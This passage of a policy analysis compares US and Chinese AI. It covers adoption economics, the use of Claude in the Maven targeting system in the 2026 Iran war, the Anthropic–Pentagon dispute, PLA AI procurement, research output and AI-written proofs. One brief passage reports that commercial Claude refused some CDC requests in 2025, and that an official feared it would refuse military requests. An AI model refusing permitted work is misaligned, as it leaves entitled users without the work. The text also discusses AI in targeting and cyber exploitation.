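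Open-weight models make adoption cheaper. For example, a local software company can adapt one to a hospital's forms without paying the developer for each request. This is one reason the State Council promotes open-source AI. But the hospital still needs chips to run the model, so free weights remove only part of the cost. Americans can also run China's open-weight models, so releasing them may speed up adoption in the United States as much as in China.

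### When a "good enough" model suffices

A strategy built on adoption assumes that being a few months behind in models does not matter much. Sheehan quotes a Chinese security scholar as saying, "The next stage of generative AI isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!" (AGI is human-level AI across all kinds of work.) It is unclear whether the leadership as a whole agrees, but the claim can be checked task by task.

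Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task by hand. With AI, the person spends c hours checking the result, and if it is wrong, does the task by hand after all. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × h.

This is less than h only if p is greater than c ÷ h. In other words, a model is worth using once its success rate exceeds the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the work.

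The table applies this to four of CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI's overall measure put about eight months apart. It assumes that every task takes eight hours by hand and four hours to check, so a model has to succeed more than half the time:

| Task | DeepSeek V4: success | DeepSeek V4: hours saved | GPT-5.5: success | GPT-5.5: hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 3.8 | 100% | 4.0 |
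| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 1.9 | 81% | 2.5 |
| Rewriting a tool in another language (PortBench) | 44% | −0.5 | 78% | 2.2 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | −1.4 | 71% | 1.7 |

The older level of ability is good enough for the first two tasks. For the last two, using the weaker model wastes time, and automation saves time only with the stronger model, which is eight months ahead.

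The result also depends on how long the work takes to check. If an automatic test could confirm a rewritten program in one hour, the threshold would fall to 12.5 percent, and both models would be worth using for all four tasks. If checking took seven hours, the threshold would be 87.5 percent, and only the mathematics would qualify.

Many of the uses that AI Plus promotes probably resemble the first two rows. Current models can translate routine documents, summarize meetings, sort invoices and answer common customer questions, and a model from eight months ago could do most of this too. A camera that spots scratched parts may need a small specialized model instead of a frontier model. In these cases, a lack of money, clean data and trained staff limits adoption more than model quality does.

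A lag of a few months matters more for long, difficult work that is expensive to check. Rewriting software is one example. Another is advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 fell far short of the best American models. Capabilities can also improve abruptly. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never managed to produce Firefox exploits, but about two months later Claude Mythos Preview produced them in large numbers.

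Medical diagnosis falls between these cases. As long as a doctor checks every result, a slightly better model saves little time. A model saves a lot of time only when it is reliable enough for the doctor to stop checking. A country whose models become that reliable eight months earlier gains eight extra months of those time savings, if its hospitals and regulators are ready.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between November 2025 and early October 2026. At that pace, adoption rises five or six percentage points in eight months, while three-quarters of firms still do not use AI. For most firms, starting to use any good model would therefore matter more than getting the newest one. That could change if the missing productivity gains are due to the models and not to the firms. Companies may need years to reorganize their work around AI, as Ding's theory predicts,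 or they may be waiting for models that can finish valuable tasks without constant checking. In the second case, adoption could speed up suddenly when such models arrive, starting where companies have access to the best ones and enough chips to run them.

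## Military use: Claude in American operations and AI in the Chinese armed forces

Like companies, armed forces have difficulty turning a good model into useful work. They also have to keep secret data on separate networks and test software before relying on it, and people can die when it fails. The American war against Iran in 2026 is the best public evidence of one military's progress. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

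### What Claude did in the war against Iran

Claude was one component of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Computer-vision models, which are not language models, mark possible targets in the images. An operator can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

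Claude was used alongside these tools. Language models let analysts query the system in plain English, search documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Maven also helped rank targets during the war, according to The News, which relayed a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the system. No public account shows how often officers followed Claude's suggestions.

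The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures don't measure how well the military chose its targets. News organizations documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors.

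Much of the gain in speed came before Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic, the first frontier developer on classified networks, only in November 2024. If an exercise can be compared with a war, the hundredfold reduction in staff must therefore have come mostly from computer vision and from connecting the data. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is the only public figure for what language models added, and nobody has published the measurements behind it.

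### How old the model was

Asia Society wrote that "recent reports" suggested planners had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 20-month-old model, because certification could not keep up with new releases. That age fits the model's release in June 2024, 20 months before the war began at the end of February 2026. But the essay does not identify the reports, and no official document or named official has confirmed which version Maven used. If planners did use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it may have been the improved model that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024, which would have been 16 months old.

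Other evidence is consistent with both older and newer models. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that government customers could use Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud. Both date from March 2024, so they would have been almost two years old. But the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, states that the military had used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, since March 2025. The order does not specify which public model Claude Gov was based on or whether Maven ran it. The 20-month claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

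Asia Society's explanation for the delay is also uncertain, because "accreditation" covers several procedures of different lengths. The essay says that approval to handle secret data in the cloud, known as Impact Level 6, can take more than 12 months. According to the court order, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. A company does not repeat that vetting for every model, but testing does recur, because a Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to replace it with a newly trained one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The order does not give the length of those tests.

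Palantir's November 2024 announcement covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and its platform was already approved for secret data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore seems to have reached classified networks within about five months of its release, or soon after. If planners were still using it in February 2026, most of its age came from the 15 months after the announcement, when nobody replaced it.

### How the dispute affected access

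In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably. Its terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

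Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried about depending on one supplier. He told Fortune (2026) that he became alarmed after Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was then the only model authorized for classified work, and Michael feared that it might refuse a request in the next operation.

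The court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere. The company could not see the military's prompts, change a model after delivery or switch it off, and its two restrictions were only contract terms. It was more conceivable that the model would refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic later resolved.

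Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. That afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for agencies like the Pentagon to switch, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The military was therefore still using Claude when it went to war soon afterward.

Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. On August 27 a court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil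 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Meanwhile the Pentagon switched suppliers. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified systems using Claude had moved to other models and that Maven had done so "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

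If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven's users had a replacement within about four and a half months of the ban. Michael had an interest in making the switch look easy, but he also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. His account suggests that a military can field a new supplier's model in much less than 20 months if its leaders insist.

The Pentagon lost little in model quality because of the ban, at least by general measures. In November, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's best model only three points below Anthropic's. But rebuilding tools around different models took time and labor. If only one American company had been near the frontier, a contract dispute could have hurt the military's position more than several months of Chinese progress.

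### Why a good model is not enough

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such systems analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. These are rough figures, but they show why integration has to be measured separately. Compare two improvements to a job that takes 100 hours:

| Improvement | Collecting data | Analysis | Total |
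|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 hours | 3 hours | 100 hours |
| A perfect model analyzes the data instantly | 97 hours | 0 hours | 97 hours |
| Connected databases make collection ten times faster | 9.7 hours | 3 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Both | 9.7 hours | 0 hours | 9.7 hours |

The perfect model alone cuts the time by 3 percent. Once the databases are connected, it cuts the remaining time by 24 percent. A better model therefore saves a force very little time until it has connected its databases.

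That work took the United States years. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 and lost Google as a partner in 2018 after the company's employees protested. By 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, many of them originally in formats that other systems could not read. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the system become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The wider effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons is unfinished, and government auditors found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide it.

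Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a general theory of such delays, called adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganize to use it. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required relatively little reorganization, so rich states could adopt them. Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and extensive reorganization, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit how they were organized.

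Horowitz expects change to be hardest for older organizations and those with a narrow idea of their main task, and easier for forces that experiment a lot.

Military language models cost less than aircraft carriers because companies have already paid to develop them. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. The organizational demands are larger, because if 20 people can do the work of 2,000, commanders have to decide what the other 1,980 should do, who checks the machine's suggestions and who answers for a mistake. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes the scholar Anthony King, who complains that writers on military AI have "fetishized" the technology and ignored the organizations around it.

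Officers also need time to train with AI and learn how much to trust it, because both too much and too little trust are dangerous. They may strike a school if they check nothing, but rechecking everything by hand removes any gain in speed.

Ordinary office work shows how much a model's connections to other software and data matter. An American official told Vincent they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, link the platform to other software or give it access to their inbox. The official did not blame the platform's models, and a newer model would not have removed these obstacles.

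### The evidence on the Chinese armed forces

Much less evidence exists about the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It has not fought a major war since 1979, so reporters have no recent Chinese campaign to reconstruct, and most of what outsiders know comes from documents about what it wants to buy.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identified 343 AI-related contracts in PLA procurement records from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included tools for analyzing intelligence, maintaining equipment and steering drones. A second CSET study, from 2025, covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many suppliers were private companies and universities outside the traditional defense industry. The two counts can't be compared to measure growth, because the studies cover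 periods of different lengths and select contracts differently.

The second study supports the view that civil-military fusion, China's policy of moving civilian technology into military use, has had some effect. Segal considers the Communist Party's stable relationship with technology companies an advantage over the United States, where the government and Anthropic ended up in court. The party can put more pressure on a company than the US government can. But Segal notes that the companies' interests do not always match the state's, and ordering a company to cooperate does not ensure that its system will work.

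Open-weight models reduce the PLA's need for suppliers' cooperation. The PLA can download DeepSeek's models and install them on a closed network, where no supplier can restrict or withdraw them. In October 2025 Reuters reported on roughly a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that in February the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support missions autonomously. The presentation came only weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show whether any unit has received the vehicle.

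According to the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on Chinese military power, Chinese language models have narrowed the gap with American ones, and the PLA is interested in using AI for drones, intelligence and decision-making. The report confirms that the PLA has access to good models and plans to use them, but it doesn't establish how many units use them every day.

Chinese military writers have themselves described serious obstacles to using AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defense experts, published from 2017 to 2022. The experts worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and networks, weak testing and systems that might fail in combat. Official military media have long criticized the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy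 troops or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, but they would struggle to notice when it was wrong.

These complaints are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the articles predate ChatGPT and an officer who wants a larger budget has a reason to describe a shortage. The tenders tend to overstate the PLA's use of AI, because they record ambitions. A purchase notice could lead to a system that thousands of soldiers use or to one that stays in a laboratory, and the most sensitive purchases may not be public. Nobody outside China can therefore estimate how long the PLA usually takes to put a model to military use after its release.

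If planners did use Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Iran, Chinese models have been good enough for that kind of work for some time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which came out 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the PLA would lack Maven's connected data, its users' practice with the system, and experience of war.

### When a slow military cancels a national lead

The distance between the world's best model and the one an armed force actually uses is

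total lag = national lag + fielding delay.

Suppose the United States has the best models, but its military fields them 20 months after release. China's models trail by 8 months, and its military fields them 6 months after release. The American military is then 20 months behind the frontier and the Chinese military is 14 months behind (8 + 6). The American military therefore uses models six months older in capability, even though the United States has the better models. If time horizons double every four months, the Chinese military could give its models tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)).

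The American force is ahead only if its delay is shorter than China's national lag and fielding delay combined. The table shows how far the answer depends on the Chinese delay, for which no figure exists:

| American fielding delay | If China fields models in 6 months | If China fields models in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | US 6 months behind | US 6 months ahead |
| 14 months | Equal | US 12 months ahead |
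| 5 months | US 9 months ahead | US 21 months ahead |

Asia Society argues that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, partly because the government already reviews models before their public release. That would support the left-hand column. But a review meant for public chatbots does not show that a model can recognize a tank or work on a military network. The PLA's own complaints about testing fit the right-hand column at least as well.

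In the first row, a cut of 15 months in the American delay would do more for the force than doubling the national lead from 8 months to 16. Where the months can be saved depends on how often the military replaces its models. If it needs D months to approve a model and installs a new one every R months, the average age of the model in use is

D + R ÷ 2.

A force that takes five months to approve a model and replaces it every 30 months uses models that are 20 months old on average. The average is the same for a force that takes 17 months to approve a model and replaces it every six months. Faster approval would help the second force a lot and the first very little, so a single report of a 20-month-old model does not show whether a force needs faster approval or more frequent replacement.

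The calculation also assumes that all models are equally well integrated into military systems. A force with an older model built into Maven may be far more effective than one whose officers type questions into the newest chatbot on a separate computer.

### Where the newest model is useful at once

AI can reach use much faster in cyber operations. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, news reports from around the middle of that month indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The delay was weeks at most, even though the Pentagon still officially considered Anthropic a supply chain risk under one of the two laws. The reports do not establish whether the agency used the model for attack or defense.

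Cyber models can be fielded this quickly because an analyst can run one on a separate machine against a copy of the target's software, without connecting it to sensors or weapons. The analyst can also check the result easily by trying the exploit on the copy. A model's suggestion that a building is a command post is harder to test. If both countries field cyber models within a month, the delays cancel out, and the force with the better national models leads by the whole national lag. Even then, an intruder needs a way into the right network, people who understand it and permission to act.

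Software development may be another exception. A model can write code for a military system without being part of it, and the finished code goes through the usual tests. CSIS says the Pentagon may already use AI this way for Maven, although neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it.

Governments can also choose to accept more risk. Asia Society argues that even the first country to build superintelligence could lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it was willing to use the system untested in an all-out strike. This argument is strong for weapons and command systems, which take a long time to connect and test, but weaker for cyber operations, where tests are quick and a lead of a few weeks may be long enough to use.

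## Scientific output: paper counts and AI-written proofs

"Scientific output" can mean a country's science as a whole, its research about AI, or the research that AI systems do. China leads the United States in highly cited papers in almost every area of technology. It also publishes more papers about AI, but American companies build more of the notable models. American AI systems proved several famous conjectures in autumn 2026, and no Chinese system is known to have matched them.

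### How ASPI counts papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their research in 74 technologies, including batteries, drones and machine learning. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published on the institute's own news site, put China ahead in 66 of them for 2020 to 2024 and the United States in the other eight. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) covers 2021 to 2025 and puts China ahead in 69. Coughter, writing for the American nonprofit SSTI, notes that from 2003 to 2007 the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies covered by an earlier version of the tracker.

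ASPI takes journal and conference papers from Web of Science, a database of academic publications. It counts a paper as high-impact if the paper is among the 10 percent most cited of its year, and it divides the credit equally among the authors. If a paper has five authors, each author's country gets 20 percent of the credit. If one of those five works in two countries, each of the two gets 10 percent.

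This method favors countries that publish more papers. Suppose one country publishes 1,000 papers and 120 of them reach the top tenth, while another publishes 400 and 80 reach it. The first country has 50 percent more papers in the top tenth, although a paper from the second is more likely to be highly cited (20 percent against 12). The method is a reasonable measure of how much good research a country does, but it does not show who has the best laboratory. It also counts a paper that opens a new field the same as one that barely makes the cutoff.

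Another measure from the same project favors the United States, which employed the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most cited 1 percent of papers. ASPI based this measure on career profiles that researchers fill in voluntarily, so it would overstate the American share if Chinese researchers fill them in less often.

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolize a technology. The risk is high if the leading country publishes at least three times as many high-impact papers as the next and has at least eight of the ten top institutions. China poses a high risk in 41 of the 74 technologies. The number of AI fields with this rating has doubled to four, and machine learning and advanced data analytics are now among them. "Monopoly" is a strong word because anyone can read the research, but the rating does show where expertise is concentrated. That matters if the expertise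 later turns into products that other countries can't make.

### Why paper counts miss the leading companies

In the latest edition, China took the lead from the United States in three fields, including natural language processing, which covers language models. Yet the best American language model was 19 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Artificial Analysis' index in November. The contrast is even greater for chips. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* ranks China first in AI hardware research, with a high monopoly risk, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

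ASPI presents its count as a sign of future strength, not a measure of current technology, so these examples do not refute it. But in AI there is reason to doubt that papers predict who will have the best systems, because different organizations write the papers and build the models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), academia produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, industry alone built 87 and academia alone built one.

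Industry accounts for about a quarter of American AI papers, compared with 18 percent of Chinese ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of data or training time of some of their largest models. If OpenAI keeps a better training method secret and a Chinese university publishes a similar one, the Chinese paper count may rise while the American count stays the same. The American total can therefore fall because companies have become more secretive, even while they do more research.

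Stanford HAI's figures also show that the United States does better the more selective the count is:

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

None of these numbers is exact. The database gives no country for 39 percent of the papers, and Stanford HAI counted only papers in English, which probably understates China's share. Stanford HAI also counts a joint paper once for each country, while ASPI splits the credit. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand. Stanford HAI's online summary of the same chapter gives 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, but the ratio is almost the same with either pair of counts.

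The American lead in the most cited AI papers is shrinking. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. The shrinking lead could mean that Chinese research is improving, that less of the best American research is being published, or both, and it isn't possible to tell which from citation counts.

### What the AI-written proofs established

爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) describes three results from OpenAI's AI systems that the company announced on October 26, 2026. One disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a nearly 30-year-old belief about how hard certain computing problems are. Another proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, in all dimensions. That proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. The Chinese mathematician Wang Hong and Joshua Zahl had become famous in early 2025 for proving the three-dimensional case.

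The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. OpenAI's proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

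A committee of five physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had already confirmed the logic. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that it was harder to check that the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, so the committee set stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

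On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Both show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The permanent is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs, and such methods do exist for the determinant.

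Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI's proof shares some ideas with Anthropic's but differs at key steps.

In September, about 10,000 copies of an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. They proved that a smooth outside force can make a smooth flow break down in finite time. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent came with Lean code and that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers without it. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

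Mathematics suits AI, as hacking does, because a model can try thousands of approaches and a computer can quickly reject the ones that fail. Biologists and chip designers often have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to make a chip, so these proofs do not show that AI is equally far ahead in other sciences.

AI-written proofs will hardly affect ASPI's ranking. ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives June 2027 as the date for adding 2026 papers. Even a proof that solves a Millennium Prize problem would count as one paper, and only if it belonged to one of the 74 fields and appeared in a publication that Web of Science covers.

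### The closest Chinese result

In October the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced that its Intern-S2 model had helped prove part of a conjecture that the French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed in 1995. The conjecture implies that every chaotic system of a certain type on complex spaces is equivalent to a simple algebraic one. *Codimension-one holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphisms* (Zhang, 2026) proves it for all spaces of complex dimension three and for some systems in higher dimensions, but the general conjecture remains open.

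Zhang says Intern-S2 helped develop the ideas over many rounds of dialogue. ScienceNet's *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题* (2026) reports that the model's first attempt was a 400-page report. The mathematicians picked out a promising route and had the model explore it, and after seven rounds its map of subproblems had grown from 15 to 389. A team at Peking University then used up to 100 AI agents at a time to write about 550,000 lines of Lean code in five days.

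Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class* calls this the first time a Chinese model has solved a world-class mathematical problem. The proof is a real advance, but the problem is less central to mathematics than those the American systems solved. Zhang's team also guided the model closely, whereas Anthropic attributes its VP ≠ VNP proof to Claude itself.

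This difference can't be reliably converted into a lag in months, because open problems have no common scale of difficulty and a company's list of proofs depends partly on which problems it tries. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained that AI companies treat mathematical problems as benchmarks. A Chinese developer with fewer chips might reasonably decide not to use them to compete on such problems.

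Still, the choice of problems probably does not explain the whole difference. Kimi K3 also trailed the best American models by a wide margin on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which were the same for every model.

### Whether published science gives its producer a lead

A published proof is available to everyone. The VP ≠ VNP papers appeared on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and China's *Science and Technology Daily* reported on them within three days. A mathematician in Beijing can check the Lean code and build on the theorem as easily as one in Boston. The case for not worrying about a gap in scientific output is that if results reach all countries at once, it matters little which country produced them.

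China may be better placed than the United States to use some published ideas. Turning a published idea into a technology takes many trained researchers, and ASPI's count is some evidence that China has them. So paper counts could be a better measure of how much research a country can absorb than of what it invents.

A company that publishes a theorem keeps the system that found it. Chinese researchers who read the VP ≠ VNP papers learn one result, but Anthropic can use its model on another problem the next day. The proofs therefore matter to strategy mainly as evidence of what American models can do, including models the public cannot use. The theorems have little immediate military or commercial value. VP ≠ VNP, for example, is an impossibility result, so it does not provide a faster algorithm.

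### Research that stays private

The opposing argument is that AI could do valuable research which its owner never publishes. The size of that advantage depends on how many useful results the owner gets and how long they stay exclusive:

results that only the leader has = new results per month × months until the rival has them.

Suppose a company's AI produces ten useful results a month. If the company publishes each result after a month, it always has ten that its rivals lack. If it publishes nothing and a rival needs eight months to discover the same things, the company has 80. A lead in models therefore gives a company a larger advantage when it keeps its results secret, and the advantage is larger still if AI speeds up research. The most valuable results to keep secret might be better ways to build AI.

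So far the delays in mathematics have been short. OpenAI's system wrote its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, eight days before the announcement. The Yang–Mills proof took longer to release because the committee wanted to check it first. The committee released the Lean proof on November 10, with some material still missing, according to Lausson (2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). It released everything else it had on November 25, a month after the announcement.

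Competition discourages secrecy in mathematics, because the credit goes to whoever publishes first. If either company had waited a day to publish on VP ≠ VNP, the other would have had the news to itself. The four-hour interval between the papers suggests that a secret result would not have stayed exclusive for long among the leading American companies. It does not show how far apart the discoveries were, since one company may have hurried to publish after seeing the other's paper. How long a secret result would stay hidden from a Chinese developer is unknown.

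Credit matters less when a result is dangerous or profitable, as in cryptography. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* relays a Washington Post report that technology companies are upgrading their encryption faster after the National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished mathematical discovery made with AI. AIAIAI.FYI also lists Anthropic's statement that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A new review group discussed Anthropic's results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, before the company announced them.

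The unpublished discovery is the best available example of the private advantage. A government that alone knew of a flaw in a widely used cipher could read its rivals' messages until they changed ciphers. However, the advantage would shrink once the government warned anyone. Other researchers would learn from the warning that a weakness exists and where to look for it, and every company that upgraded its encryption would leave less to exploit. The government would have to choose between protecting its own companies and keeping the secret.

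Private research can also leak through the tools that researchers use. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, while working with an Anthropic researcher on a problem close to Navier–Stokes. *AI智能体八十八小时解出千禧年难题之一 引起“抢发”数学家成果争议* (张, 2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether his Codex sessions had reached the training data of the model that solved the problem. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work, but it could not completely rule out that data from its products had contributed to training. A laboratory can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

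## Eight possible worlds: how beliefs about superintelligence decide which gap matters

Two officials can agree on every measurement of the gaps between American and Chinese AI and still disagree about which one matters, because they expect different things from the technology. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the government, tried to make these expectations explicit in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026.

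### Three questions and eight answers

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress hits limits for a time and stays uneven across tasks. They also ask whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, and whether China is racing to build the best models or mainly using AI and imitating what others build. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

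In the last column of the table, "stated" marks a priority that Sullivan and Feldman name, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their description. The other columns summarize what they wrote.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | American policy | Gap that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible | Frontier capability (stated) |
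| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead; persuade other countries to trust it | Effective compute, which limits how fast China could start racing (inferred) |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; prepare for cyber and biological threats | Time between a breakthrough and its copies (inferred) |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses or block others; invest in robotics | Forward-looking lag (inferred), then use of American AI abroad (stated) |
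| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Support industry for the long term; spread AI at home, in the military and abroad | Economic and military use (stated) |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry | Economic use at home (inferred) |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad; consider releasing open models | Use of American AI abroad (stated) |
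| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default | Use of American AI abroad (stated) |

Which gap matters depends mostly on whether superintelligence is coming. If it is, the gaps in models, compute and time matter most; otherwise, the gap in use does. China's strategy mainly changes how urgent the contest is. Sullivan and Feldman often use "diffusion" to mean foreign sales, which is a different gap from use at home. For example, American firms could use AI more than Chinese firms while most other countries ran Chinese models.

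A policy that is good in one world can be harmful in another. Export controls are central in World 1, but in World 7 China could copy American advances anyway, and the controls might hurt American sales abroad. Secrecy protects the lead in World 1 but gains little in World 7. Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and check whether the policy would still work, or at least be reversible, in the most dangerous worlds.

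Chinese developers have followed the best American models within months, but Huawei is years from matching Nvidia's output, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not clearly support either answer about catching up. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that software may be easier to copy than hardware, yet their table has only one answer for both.

The three answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World 2, China would probably start racing "overnight". Worlds 2 and 4 might therefore last only until Beijing noticed that superintelligence was close.

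### Why a few months could be decisive

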